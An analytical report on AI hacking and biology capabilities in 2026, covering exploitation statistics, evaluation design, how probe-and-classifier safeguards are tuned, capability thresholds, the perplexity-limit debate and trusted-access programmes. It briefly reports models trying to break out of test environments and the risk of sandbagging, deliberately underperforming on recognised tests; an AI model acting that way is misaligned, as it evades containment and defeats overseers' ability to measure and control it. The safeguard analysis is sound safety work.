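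If the share of flaws that are exploited held steady at 1.4%, the number exploited would still rise with the total, reaching 1,400 out of 100,000. The true number is probably lower, since Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines several catalogues, shows 674 new listings of exploited flaws in the first eight months. According to the tracker, the ratio of exploited to recorded flaws is also unreliable, because more organisations can now record a flaw, which inflates only the recorded total. Growth rates are a safer comparison.

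VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, while the exploited share fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. For VulnCheck and Google, the table's figures for growth in recorded flaws come from Epoch AI's monthly totals.

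| Source and period | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against first half of 2025 | +48% | about +10% |
| Talos, October 2026 against a year earlier | +105% | +37% |
| Google, monthly average for January–August 2026 against 2025 | +79% | +67% |

In all three sources, the number of exploited flaws grew more slowly than the number of recorded ones, though the gap is small in Google's count. The size of the gap varies because the sources define exploitation differently. Attackers also don't seem especially drawn to flaws that people found with AI. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

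Exploitation could grow more slowly even if the models are skilled, because defenders do much of the searching and most attackers couldn't use the restricted models. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published fixes and attack systems whose owners haven't installed them yet. That takes skill at exploit development, and it could do a lot of damage without adding many flaws to the list of exploited flaws. Each flaw also counts once, whether attackers use it against one company or thousands.

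### What would test the attention hypothesis

The most direct test would be to evaluate hazardous and harmless fields with equal effort. An evaluator would write new private tasks in fields such as exploit development, programming, contract drafting and historical research, and measure how long experts take to do each one. Each model would get the same number of attempts, the same amount of computation and equally careful prompting in every field. Testing several generations of models this way would show whether they still improved faster at security tasks. Some of the tasks would have to be ones that only people can grade, because otherwise the test couldn't separate the effect of evaluators' attention from the effect of tasks being easy to check.

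The closest existing approximation is a comparison of AISI's time horizons with METR's. These showed no lead for security over software engineering up to February 2026, so evaluators' attention alone could explain the impression at that time that security was pulling ahead. But programming is also heavily tested, so the comparison doesn't show what happened in fields that are rarely tested.

Evaluators could also look at hazardous fields that get little testing. Chemistry is a good candidate because it appears in many safety frameworks but has few public tests. Old open-weight models are still available, so a researcher could build a demanding chemistry test now and run it on several years of models. Steep growth in scores would show that a hazardous skill had been improving quickly while few people were testing it. If scores rose only as fast as general capability, that would count against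 the idea that hazardous fields are special. Evaluators' attention and the ease of checking results would then be better explanations for security's prominence.

### When heavy testing hides skill

Close attention can also make a field look less advanced. Models may saturate the tests soonest in the most heavily tested field, and token limits like AISI's hold back the newest models most. Both problems would make recent growth in security look slower than it was.

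Even a perfect score on a hard test may be weak evidence of what a model could do in a real attack. Slater told Axios that current tests cover "the most bare bones fundamentals" and are far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater added that models increasingly try to break out of their test environments, which makes it harder to study them in isolation.

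A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues mention this as a way advanced AI could undermine risk management, and OpenAI's framework tracks it as a separate risk. Testers can't detect it from a low score alone, because a model that hides a skill gets the same score as one that lacks it. More testing of the same kind wouldn't help, and might give the model more practice at recognising tests if the results ended up in its training data.

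## How classifiers for security and biology requests are tuned

A developer can release a model it considers dangerously good at hacking or biology if it keeps the riskiest requests away from the model. Anthropic mainly does this with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag requests or answers in a safeguarded field. Making a classifier stricter stops more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. A more capable model calls for stricter settings because misuse could do more damage, but a more accurate classifier can reduce wrongful blocks without missing more misuse. Both changes happened in 2026, and by November users of Anthropic's best public model were blocked less often than at its launch in June.

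### From a request to a block

The safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September model, describes the model's security safeguards. A detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity as the model processes each request. The probe passes anything that looks related to security to the classifier, a separate language model that examines the conversation. In simplified form, the two together produce a score, and the system blocks the request if the score is above a cut-off. On most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model then answers instead, which is called a fallback.

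Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company trains its biology classifier. Anthropic first writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, to separate safeguarded content from allowed content. It then prepares training examples based on the rules, trains the classifier on them, and checks that the classifier still flags harmful requests. Anthropic also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless but resemble the ones it wants to catch, a band it calls the safety margin.

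The rules classify security requests as benign, low-risk dual-use, high-risk dual-use or prohibited. The model's response depends on the category, according to IT Brief New Zealand. For the general public, Fable 5.1 blocks prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests. These include writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's systems with permission to find the weak points. Benign use includes writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to a break-in.

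### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose that the classifier's score is an accurate probability p that a request is misuse. Blocking a harmless request has a cost c, because the user gets a worse answer or none. Answering a harmful request has a cost H, the extra harm that the strong model makes possible compared with the fallback. On average, blocking costs (1 − p) × c and answering costs p × H. The developer should block when answering costs more, which gives this rule:

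block if p > c / (c + H)

The numbers in this table are invented and only illustrate how the rule behaves:

| Cost of a wrongful block (c) | Extra harm from misuse (H) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

When H is much larger than c, a tenfold rise in H cuts the cut-off to about a tenth, as in the last two rows. If a new model could do ten times as much extra harm as the old one, its developer should start blocking requests with about a tenth of the probability of misuse that the old cut-off required.

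H counts only what the strong model adds beyond the fallback. If the fallback could help an attacker just as much, H would be zero and blocking would achieve nothing. So the same question may need to be handled differently on different models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Claude Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields. Fable 5 passes many of the same questions to a weaker model.

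In security, the extra harm, H, is clearly large. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, wrote full Firefox exploits in 98% of its attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the fallback for security requests. The gap is harder to see in biology, where the fallback is now Opus 5, which did at least as well as Mythos 5 on the Virology Capabilities Test. The extra harm there would have to come from longer research projects, where Mythos 5 seemed stronger.

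Nobody can measure H precisely, especially for a biological weapon, so the formula is more useful for showing which way a cut-off should move than for calculating one. Anthropic has publicly reasoned the same way, saying it accepted many wrongful blocks in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. In an invented example, 10 of 1 million requests are harmful. A classifier that detects 90% of the harmful requests and flags 2% of the harmless ones would block 9 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 2,200 blocked requests would be harmful.

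Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile again depends on c and H. Blocking 20,000 harmless requests to stop 9 harmful ones is worthwhile if one harmful answer does more damage than about 2,200 wrongful blocks. That is plausible for serious help with a biological weapon, but much less so for help with defacing a website.

Checking requests in two stages can reduce the number of wrongful blocks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe sends 10% of harmless requests to the classifier, which blocks 5% of those. Together they block 0.5% of harmless requests, or 5,000 in a million. But they also block a harmful request only if both flag it. If each catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it, the pair catches about 90%.

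A developer can also reduce blocks by raising the cut-off, which lets more misuse through, or by rewriting the rules to permit more. A drop in blocks is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has become more accurate.

### Fable's settings from June to November 2026

Anthropic reported a figure for each version of Fable's safeguards. Each figure measures something different, so combining them would be meaningless.

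| When | Model | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 at launch | under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback of any kind |
| August | Fable 5, updated | about 85% fewer | Fallbacks on biology requests |
| September | Fable 5.1 | about 60% fewer | Security interventions per Claude Code session, compared with Fable 5 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | about 55% fewer | All blocks in early testing, compared with Fable 5.1 |

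At launch, Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology requests, whereas Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it broadened the blocking because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

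The launch figure of under 5% includes sessions in which the classifier flagged requests that Anthropic wanted flagged, such as suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. It is therefore not a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a classifier flags. It is also an average over all users, most of whom rarely ask about biology or security. If, hypothetically, 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, biologists would find the model useless for their work while the other 97% of sessions ran normally.

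For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer far more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

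It is not entirely clear what fell by 85%. The August announcement applies the figure to biology fallbacks in general, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Either such questions had made up nearly all the biology fallbacks, or one of the descriptions is imprecise.

In September, Anthropic relaxed one of its security rules to let Fable 5.1 search source code, the text that programmers write, for flaws. The model still can't search compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that users receive. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, but attackers often have only the compiled version. Anthropic therefore treats searching compiled programs for flaws as mainly an attacker's technique, though it accepts that some people do it for innocent reasons.

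Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in security because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. Under the cut-off rule, a higher H means a wider margin. Fable 5.1's security classifier still triggers more often than the one on Opus 5, a model that is weaker at writing exploits.

Security interventions in Claude Code fell by about 60%, even though a wider margin would normally mean more blocks. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to the new permission to search source code, and the rest presumably came from a more accurate classifier. At one point the company describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. This overstates the drop in false positives, because Anthropic used to block some of the newly allowed requests on purpose.

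Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on a sample of security-related sessions that an AI grader had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The sample came from people using Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so it may not match what people ask of Fable.

The November model, Fable 5.2, blocks fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in early testing. An overall reduction of 55% would mean that roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in security, assuming there were few blocks of other kinds. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing, penetration testing and most biology research.

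The classifiers blocked fewer requests even though the model had again become better at security work. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. There was less reason to tighten the biology classifiers. In the thezvi blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's second threshold, the one for new weapons.

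Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the classifier or the rules have become more precise. The robustness claim is hard to check from published results because Fable 5.1's classifier had already flagged every harmful request in Anthropic's own security test. A perfect score gives little idea of how the classifier would handle harder cases.

### What the blocks cost users

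Security professionals complained soon after Fable 5's launch. Varin Khera, co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, told SecurityWeek that terms central to routine defensive work, such as references to catalogued flaws, frequently triggered the fallback. Khera said that professionals lose access to the model "precisely when their work demands it most." Khera, who thought Anthropic had reported a 5% false-positive rate, found a much higher one. A security specialist should expect far more fallbacks than the average user, so Khera's experience doesn't conflict with Anthropic's figure.

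Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* objects more broadly that safeguards that stop defensive work can make defence slower than attack, because attackers using AI don't have to wait for Anthropic's permission. On this view, the harm of blocking a defender includes the damage attackers do through a flaw the defender would have fixed. That makes c larger, which raises the cut-off, so the objection supports looser settings in security. It is weaker for exploit writing, where the strong model adds most to what an attacker could do.

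Programmers who weren't working on security had trouble too. it-daily reports that Fable 5 sometimes fell back during routine tasks, especially low-level programming in languages such as C and Rust. One apparent trigger was the word "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in Rust.

The immunologist Derya Unutmaz of the Jackson Laboratory complained that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The model rejected nearly all biology requests at the time, so a block on that word would be unsurprising.

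These complaints are anecdotes and can't show how often requests were wrongly blocked, but test scores give some idea of the effect on performance. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June under US export controls and restored it in July with an additional security classifier. Mercor, which tests models on professional tasks, found that the restored model scored 54.8% on its software engineering test, roughly ten points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the same test, so the drop roughly halved Fable 5's lead over it. Scores on Mercor's tests of other professional work barely changed.

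Anthropic's own results from September show a similar loss. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the safeguards probably removed more than half of the model's lead over Opus 5 on that test.

The blocks also interfered with independent evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A low score could therefore reflect Opus 4.8's ability instead of Fable 5's.

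An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats, and that it was working to reduce these errors "as fast as possible." In the same statement, Anthropic apologized only for hidden limits on requests about developing AI models. In August, it told biologists that it had known the launch settings would frustrate them and had chosen those settings so that people in other fields could use the model.

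Mowshowitz defends that choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic could not realistically have launched Fable 5 with fallbacks in 1% of cases instead of 5%, so the practical alternative was to give everyone Opus 4.8 all the time. Users who disliked the blocks could still choose Opus 4.8. This is a good defence of the launch, because a fallback left even the most affected users about as well off as before. It weakens the longer strict settings last, and Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to bring the rate down to 1% and eventually 0.1%.

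### How OpenAI and Google handle the same trade-off

OpenAI relies partly on training the main model to refuse. It says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful security requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. It planned to extend Astra's advanced security features from the first testers to more defenders. A wrongful refusal is worse for the user than a fallback, because the user gets no answer at all.

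Some of OpenAI's other precautions have little to do with users' requests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the "Critical" rating led the company to isolate the model more strictly and encrypt its checkpoints. Encryption makes the model harder to steal but doesn't affect how often harmless questions are refused.

OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Moving a cut-off can't produce both improvements, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. OpenAI must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on the requests it tested. But the comparison covered many kinds of harm, so it doesn't give an error rate for security or biology.

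In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level for biology in its risk policy, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts. OpenAI says it is now applying the same principle to security.

According to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Google restricts the most security-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash to a separate access tier, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their models. Separate tiers let a developer set a strict cut-off for the public without applying it to every professional, but we can't tell from this how strict Google's public setting is.

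### When harmless and harmful requests look the same

Better classifiers can't solve the whole problem, because some harmless requests are identical to harmful ones. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Another example, from Anthropic, is captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about either step could come from someone developing a medicine or from someone planning to hurt people, who would have good reason to make the work look like ordinary research.

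Anthropic acknowledges that security has the same difficulty. In a dispute in June, experts judged the same kind of output very differently. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon was concerned that it had got Fable 5 to write proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Security teams often use them to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work.

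Suppose that one in every 10,000 people who send a particular virology question intends harm (an invented figure). If the classifier's only input is the text of the question, the probability of harmful intent, p, is 0.01% for every sender, and retraining cannot distinguish the one harmful sender from the other 9,999. The developer has to block all of them or none. Under the cut-off rule, blocking them all is better if a harmful answer does more than about 10,000 times as much damage as a wrongful block.

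The August update helped patients and students much more than virologists. Everyday health questions differ from weapons research in wording and content, so a better classifier could learn to let them through. Professional research often resembles weapons research in both respects.

Published false-positive figures also leave out most of the harmless research requests that classifiers block. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if its rules weren't meant to cover the request. When a vaccine researcher asks a harmless virology question and gets a fallback, the classifier has worked as designed, so the block isn't counted. Anthropic could therefore bring its false-positive rate close to zero while Fable remained unusable for that researcher. Programmes for vetted users address this by telling the developer who is asking, so it can serve the researcher without serving everyone who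 sends the same question.

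## When to tighten or relax safeguards as models improve

A good classifier takes weeks or months to build, so a developer has to start tightening its safeguards before it knows how dangerous its next model will be. It therefore needs a forecast, and the right kind depends on whether models' skills in hacking and biology improve at the same rate as their general capability or faster. The decision to relax safeguards instead depends mostly on what an attacker could do without the restricted model.

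### How much warning a developer gets

Suppose that serious harm becomes possible at a hacking score of 160 and that the best model now scores 150 (both numbers are invented). The developer's warning time is:

months of warning = 12 × (threshold − current score) / points gained per year

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the general capability of leading models grows by 16.6 points a year. If hacking capability grows at the same pace, the developer has about seven months.

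Under proportional growth, the general index can serve as this warning. Someone first has to test hacking directly to find which general score corresponds to the dangerous level. The developer can then track only the index, which several organisations already estimate.

Under excess growth, the general index is misleading, and only tests of hacking would show how close the danger was. If hacking ability improves two and a half times as fast as general capability, it gains the ten points in less than three months, while the general index rises by only four.

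Even a trend in hacking scores can give wrong predictions. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the security trend, so a developer relying on that trend in early 2026 would have scheduled its safeguards for November instead of April. Developers therefore have to test each new model, and do so again late in training, because an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was much weaker than the version that partners received.

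If the main concern is whether a model crosses a threshold, the growth rate matters only for predicting when that will happen. Suppose a developer needs four months to build a classifier and allows seven more for a surprise like April's. At a growth rate of 16.6 points a year, it should start work when its best model is 15 points below the threshold. Slower growth after the crossing is no reason to relax safeguards, because the model can still do the harm.

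Models' hacking ability seems to have grown mostly in proportion to their general ability, except for one burst in exploit development. A general capability index is therefore a reasonable way to decide when to begin expensive security tests, but a low score doesn't justify skipping them.

### The thresholds companies use

In their safety frameworks, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and use weapons of mass destruction. When a model reaches one of these capabilities, the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

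OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. In security, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. In biology, the 2025 version defines High models as those that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Critical models include those that could help experts create dangerous new ones.

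The level determines when safeguards must be in place. At Critical, OpenAI needs them during development as well as before release, according to a Korean summary of its September announcement (*Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026)). This makes sense for hacking, since a model that can break into well-protected systems could cause damage during testing.

In November OpenAI rated both of its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical in security and High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In biology, Anthropic similarly treats its recent Mythos models as past its threshold for help with known weapons but short of the one for new weapons. On security, it has said less precisely that models of this class present significant risks.

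On OpenAI's scale, its models have gone further in cybersecurity than in biology. In biology, both companies next have to decide whether a model could help create new weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical levels in biology.

These policies can change while a model is in development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical level in security. The company had also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. Developers have an incentive to avoid overhead like this, which is a good reason to define thresholds before a model reaches them.

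### When tests can no longer rule a danger out

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs a test that the model fails many times. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures could still come from a fairly dangerous model. By the same reasoning, a hundred failures in a row lower the highest plausible success rate from 26% to about 3%.

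A saturated test can't provide this evidence at all, because the best models rarely fail it.

When models saturate a test, the developer can build a harder one. This worked in security, where new cyber ranges and exploit benchmarks replaced the saturated ones. In biology, a better test may mean a laboratory trial, which is slow. The large novice trial ran in the summer of 2025, and by the time its results came out in 2026, developers had released several newer models.

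The remaining choices are to rely on expert judgement or to act as though the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic took the second approach with known weapons, although it said that it was hard to be fully confident. That is sensible when a missed danger could be catastrophic, but it has a drawback besides the blocked requests. If a company declares a threshold crossed whenever its tests can no longer measure a model's abilities, outsiders can't easily tell whether a new restriction reflects a more capable model or an inadequate test.

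A company that tightens safeguards because it is unsure whether a model is dangerous should therefore specify what evidence would let it relax them. For biology, that could be a trial, large enough to detect a real benefit, in which people with the model do no better at a demanding but harmless task than people without it.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a general yardstick for deciding when developers should slow down. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which is also called pretraining loss:

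log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 40% has a log-perplexity of 0.92. At 50% it falls to 0.69, so lower is better.

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a resulting proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

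On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The proposal is mainly about keeping people in control of very capable AI. It bears on hacking and weapons only indirectly, because a general limit would also slow any hazardous skills that grow with general capability.

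Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The following figures, reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the general index:

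| Model | Pretraining loss | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan thinks a model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a high loss may also be capable.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could game the measure by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could be very capable.

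Companies can't simply compare their log-perplexities either, because the figure depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −90 for each. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that divides it into 130 has a log-perplexity of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a common text.

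Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk that models act against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks with rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

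Perplexity is still informative. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falling loss has accompanied advances in cybersecurity as well as in reasoning and mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. The time models would take to pass through Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 has therefore dropped from 11 months to less than seven weeks, which may be too little time to build a precise classifier for an unexpected ability.

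OpenAI measured those losses on a small set of its own code, so part of the acceleration may come from newer models training on more code. This is less of a worry because Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference among open-weight models, though OpenAI's models may differ.

### What a perplexity limit could mean for hacking

Pachocki's and Kaplan's figures are about general capability, so we can only infer their consequences for hacking. Developers can improve a model's hacking skill through checkable rewards. Because most of that improvement would come after pretraining, perplexity would be a poor warning of it.

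A limit based only on perplexity would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, alike. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the two models have about the same perplexity. Yet GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which no model had done before April 2026.

A limit meant to slow general progress could also change which skills grow fastest. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would probably put more computing into reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply to tasks that can be checked automatically, such as programming and hacking. Those skills might then pull further ahead of ones that models learn mainly from reading, including much of biology.

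This effect has a limit if reinforcement learning works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally, as the experiments with artificial word problems suggest. A fixed level of pretraining would then eventually limit gains in hacking too, but nobody knows how much a model could improve before that.

Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how much a cap might slow general progress. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts general capability from perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If a dangerous level were ten points away, models would reach it in about 17 months with a cap, compared with 9 months without one.

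This estimate may be too optimistic about the cap. The developers in Ivanov's data could still improve pretraining, and under a cap they would have more reason to improve everything else. The leading companies have also moved faster. From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points in about a year with almost no change in loss. But models learned to reason at length during that period, so the gain may be hard to repeat.

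Kaplan would measure a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The general capability measure would include gains from reinforcement learning, so it would indicate hacking risk better than perplexity does. But it could still miss a jump in exploit development alone, so neither company's general measure can replace security tests.

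### Who gets looser safeguards

Thresholds tell a developer when to restrict a model, and trusted-access programmes let it make exceptions. Four of them cover security and the life sciences:

| Programme | Who can take part | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected partners, about 50 by May 2026 | Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Approved security professionals, such as penetration testers | Fewer blocks on professional security work |
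| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted defenders | Security abilities that OpenAI restricts for other users |

The life sciences programme follows a promise that Anthropic made in August to give professional biologists a separate route to its best models.

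Vetting helps because it lowers the chance that a given request is misuse. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public who ask a question intends harm, but only one in a million vetted users does. The cut-off rule then justifies blocking vetted users only if a harmful answer would do about a hundred times the damage needed to justify blocking the public.

Most of this benefit disappears if attackers can take over vetted accounts. If they controlled one account in 10,000, the vetted group would be about as risky as the public, and its members would have a less restricted model. A programme therefore needs strong account security and some monitoring of what members do.

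Credentials are also a weaker safeguard against governments than against lone attackers. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. These programmes can employ qualified scientists at real institutions, who may look much like the people a verification scheme is meant to help.

Critics are more worried about legitimate users who can't get access. Luta Security's objection to blocks on defensive work also applies to slow vetting, because attackers can act while a defender waits for approval. This is a strong argument for fast approval and for leaving routine defensive work open to everyone, but not for giving everyone a model that writes working exploits.

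Selecting partners also favours organisations that a developer already knows. Fifty large partners can protect software that billions of people use, but an independent researcher or the only IT worker at a small hospital may never apply. They still benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but they get no help with their own badly configured networks. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US government had approved, so access depended on the government's judgement as well as on need.

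Anthropic's decision to let all Fable users search source code for flaws gives access to more of these people than a verification scheme could. It allows a task that mostly helps defenders while still blocking exploit writing. Developers should reserve verification for work that can't be split into a mostly defensive task and a harmful one.

### How open-weight models reduce the value of a restriction

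A safeguard protects people only from harm that an attacker couldn't do with another tool. Blocking a skill in a company's own model achieves much less when attackers can download a model with the same skill and remove its protections. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, so a restriction on hacking delays attackers by roughly that long.

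The restriction loses its value gradually. A downloaded model needs expensive hardware or a rented server, and a similar benchmark score doesn't guarantee similar performance in a real attack. AISI found, for instance, that GLM-5.2 was further behind in simulated networks than on short tasks. A company that runs its own model can also detect suspicious use and close the account, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

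By the time an open-weight model catches up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic will have a stronger closed model whose additional skill isn't available for download. The arrival of an equally good open-weight model is therefore a reason to relax safeguards on the older closed model, or on tasks the open-weight model can also do, but not to remove them from the newest model.

### The case for relaxing in security

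In security, restricting a model gives defenders months to search their software with it, fix the flaws they find and distribute the repairs before attackers have anything comparable. Each repair permanently removes a target. Once attackers can download a comparable model, continuing to block the same skill mainly hinders defenders.

For example, the downloadable model GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes into working exploits, so blocking a closed model from doing the same work now protects Firefox users less than it would have in April. The block could still hinder defenders, who may need an exploit to find out how urgent a fix is.

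The case against relaxing safeguards is that repairs have been slow. By early November, maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of the possible flaws Anthropic had counted. Even when maintainers publish a patch, many organisations install it late or never. If a restriction ends on a fixed date, the tools may spread while most of the flaws remain.

Developers should therefore base decisions to relax safeguards on whether flaws have been repaired, as well as on how much time has passed. They could first relax safeguards on work involving flaws that most users have patched, and keep blocking attacks on software that is still widely exposed. They could also speed up repairs by paying people to review and fix flaws, since the shortage of human labour now seems a bigger obstacle than finding flaws.

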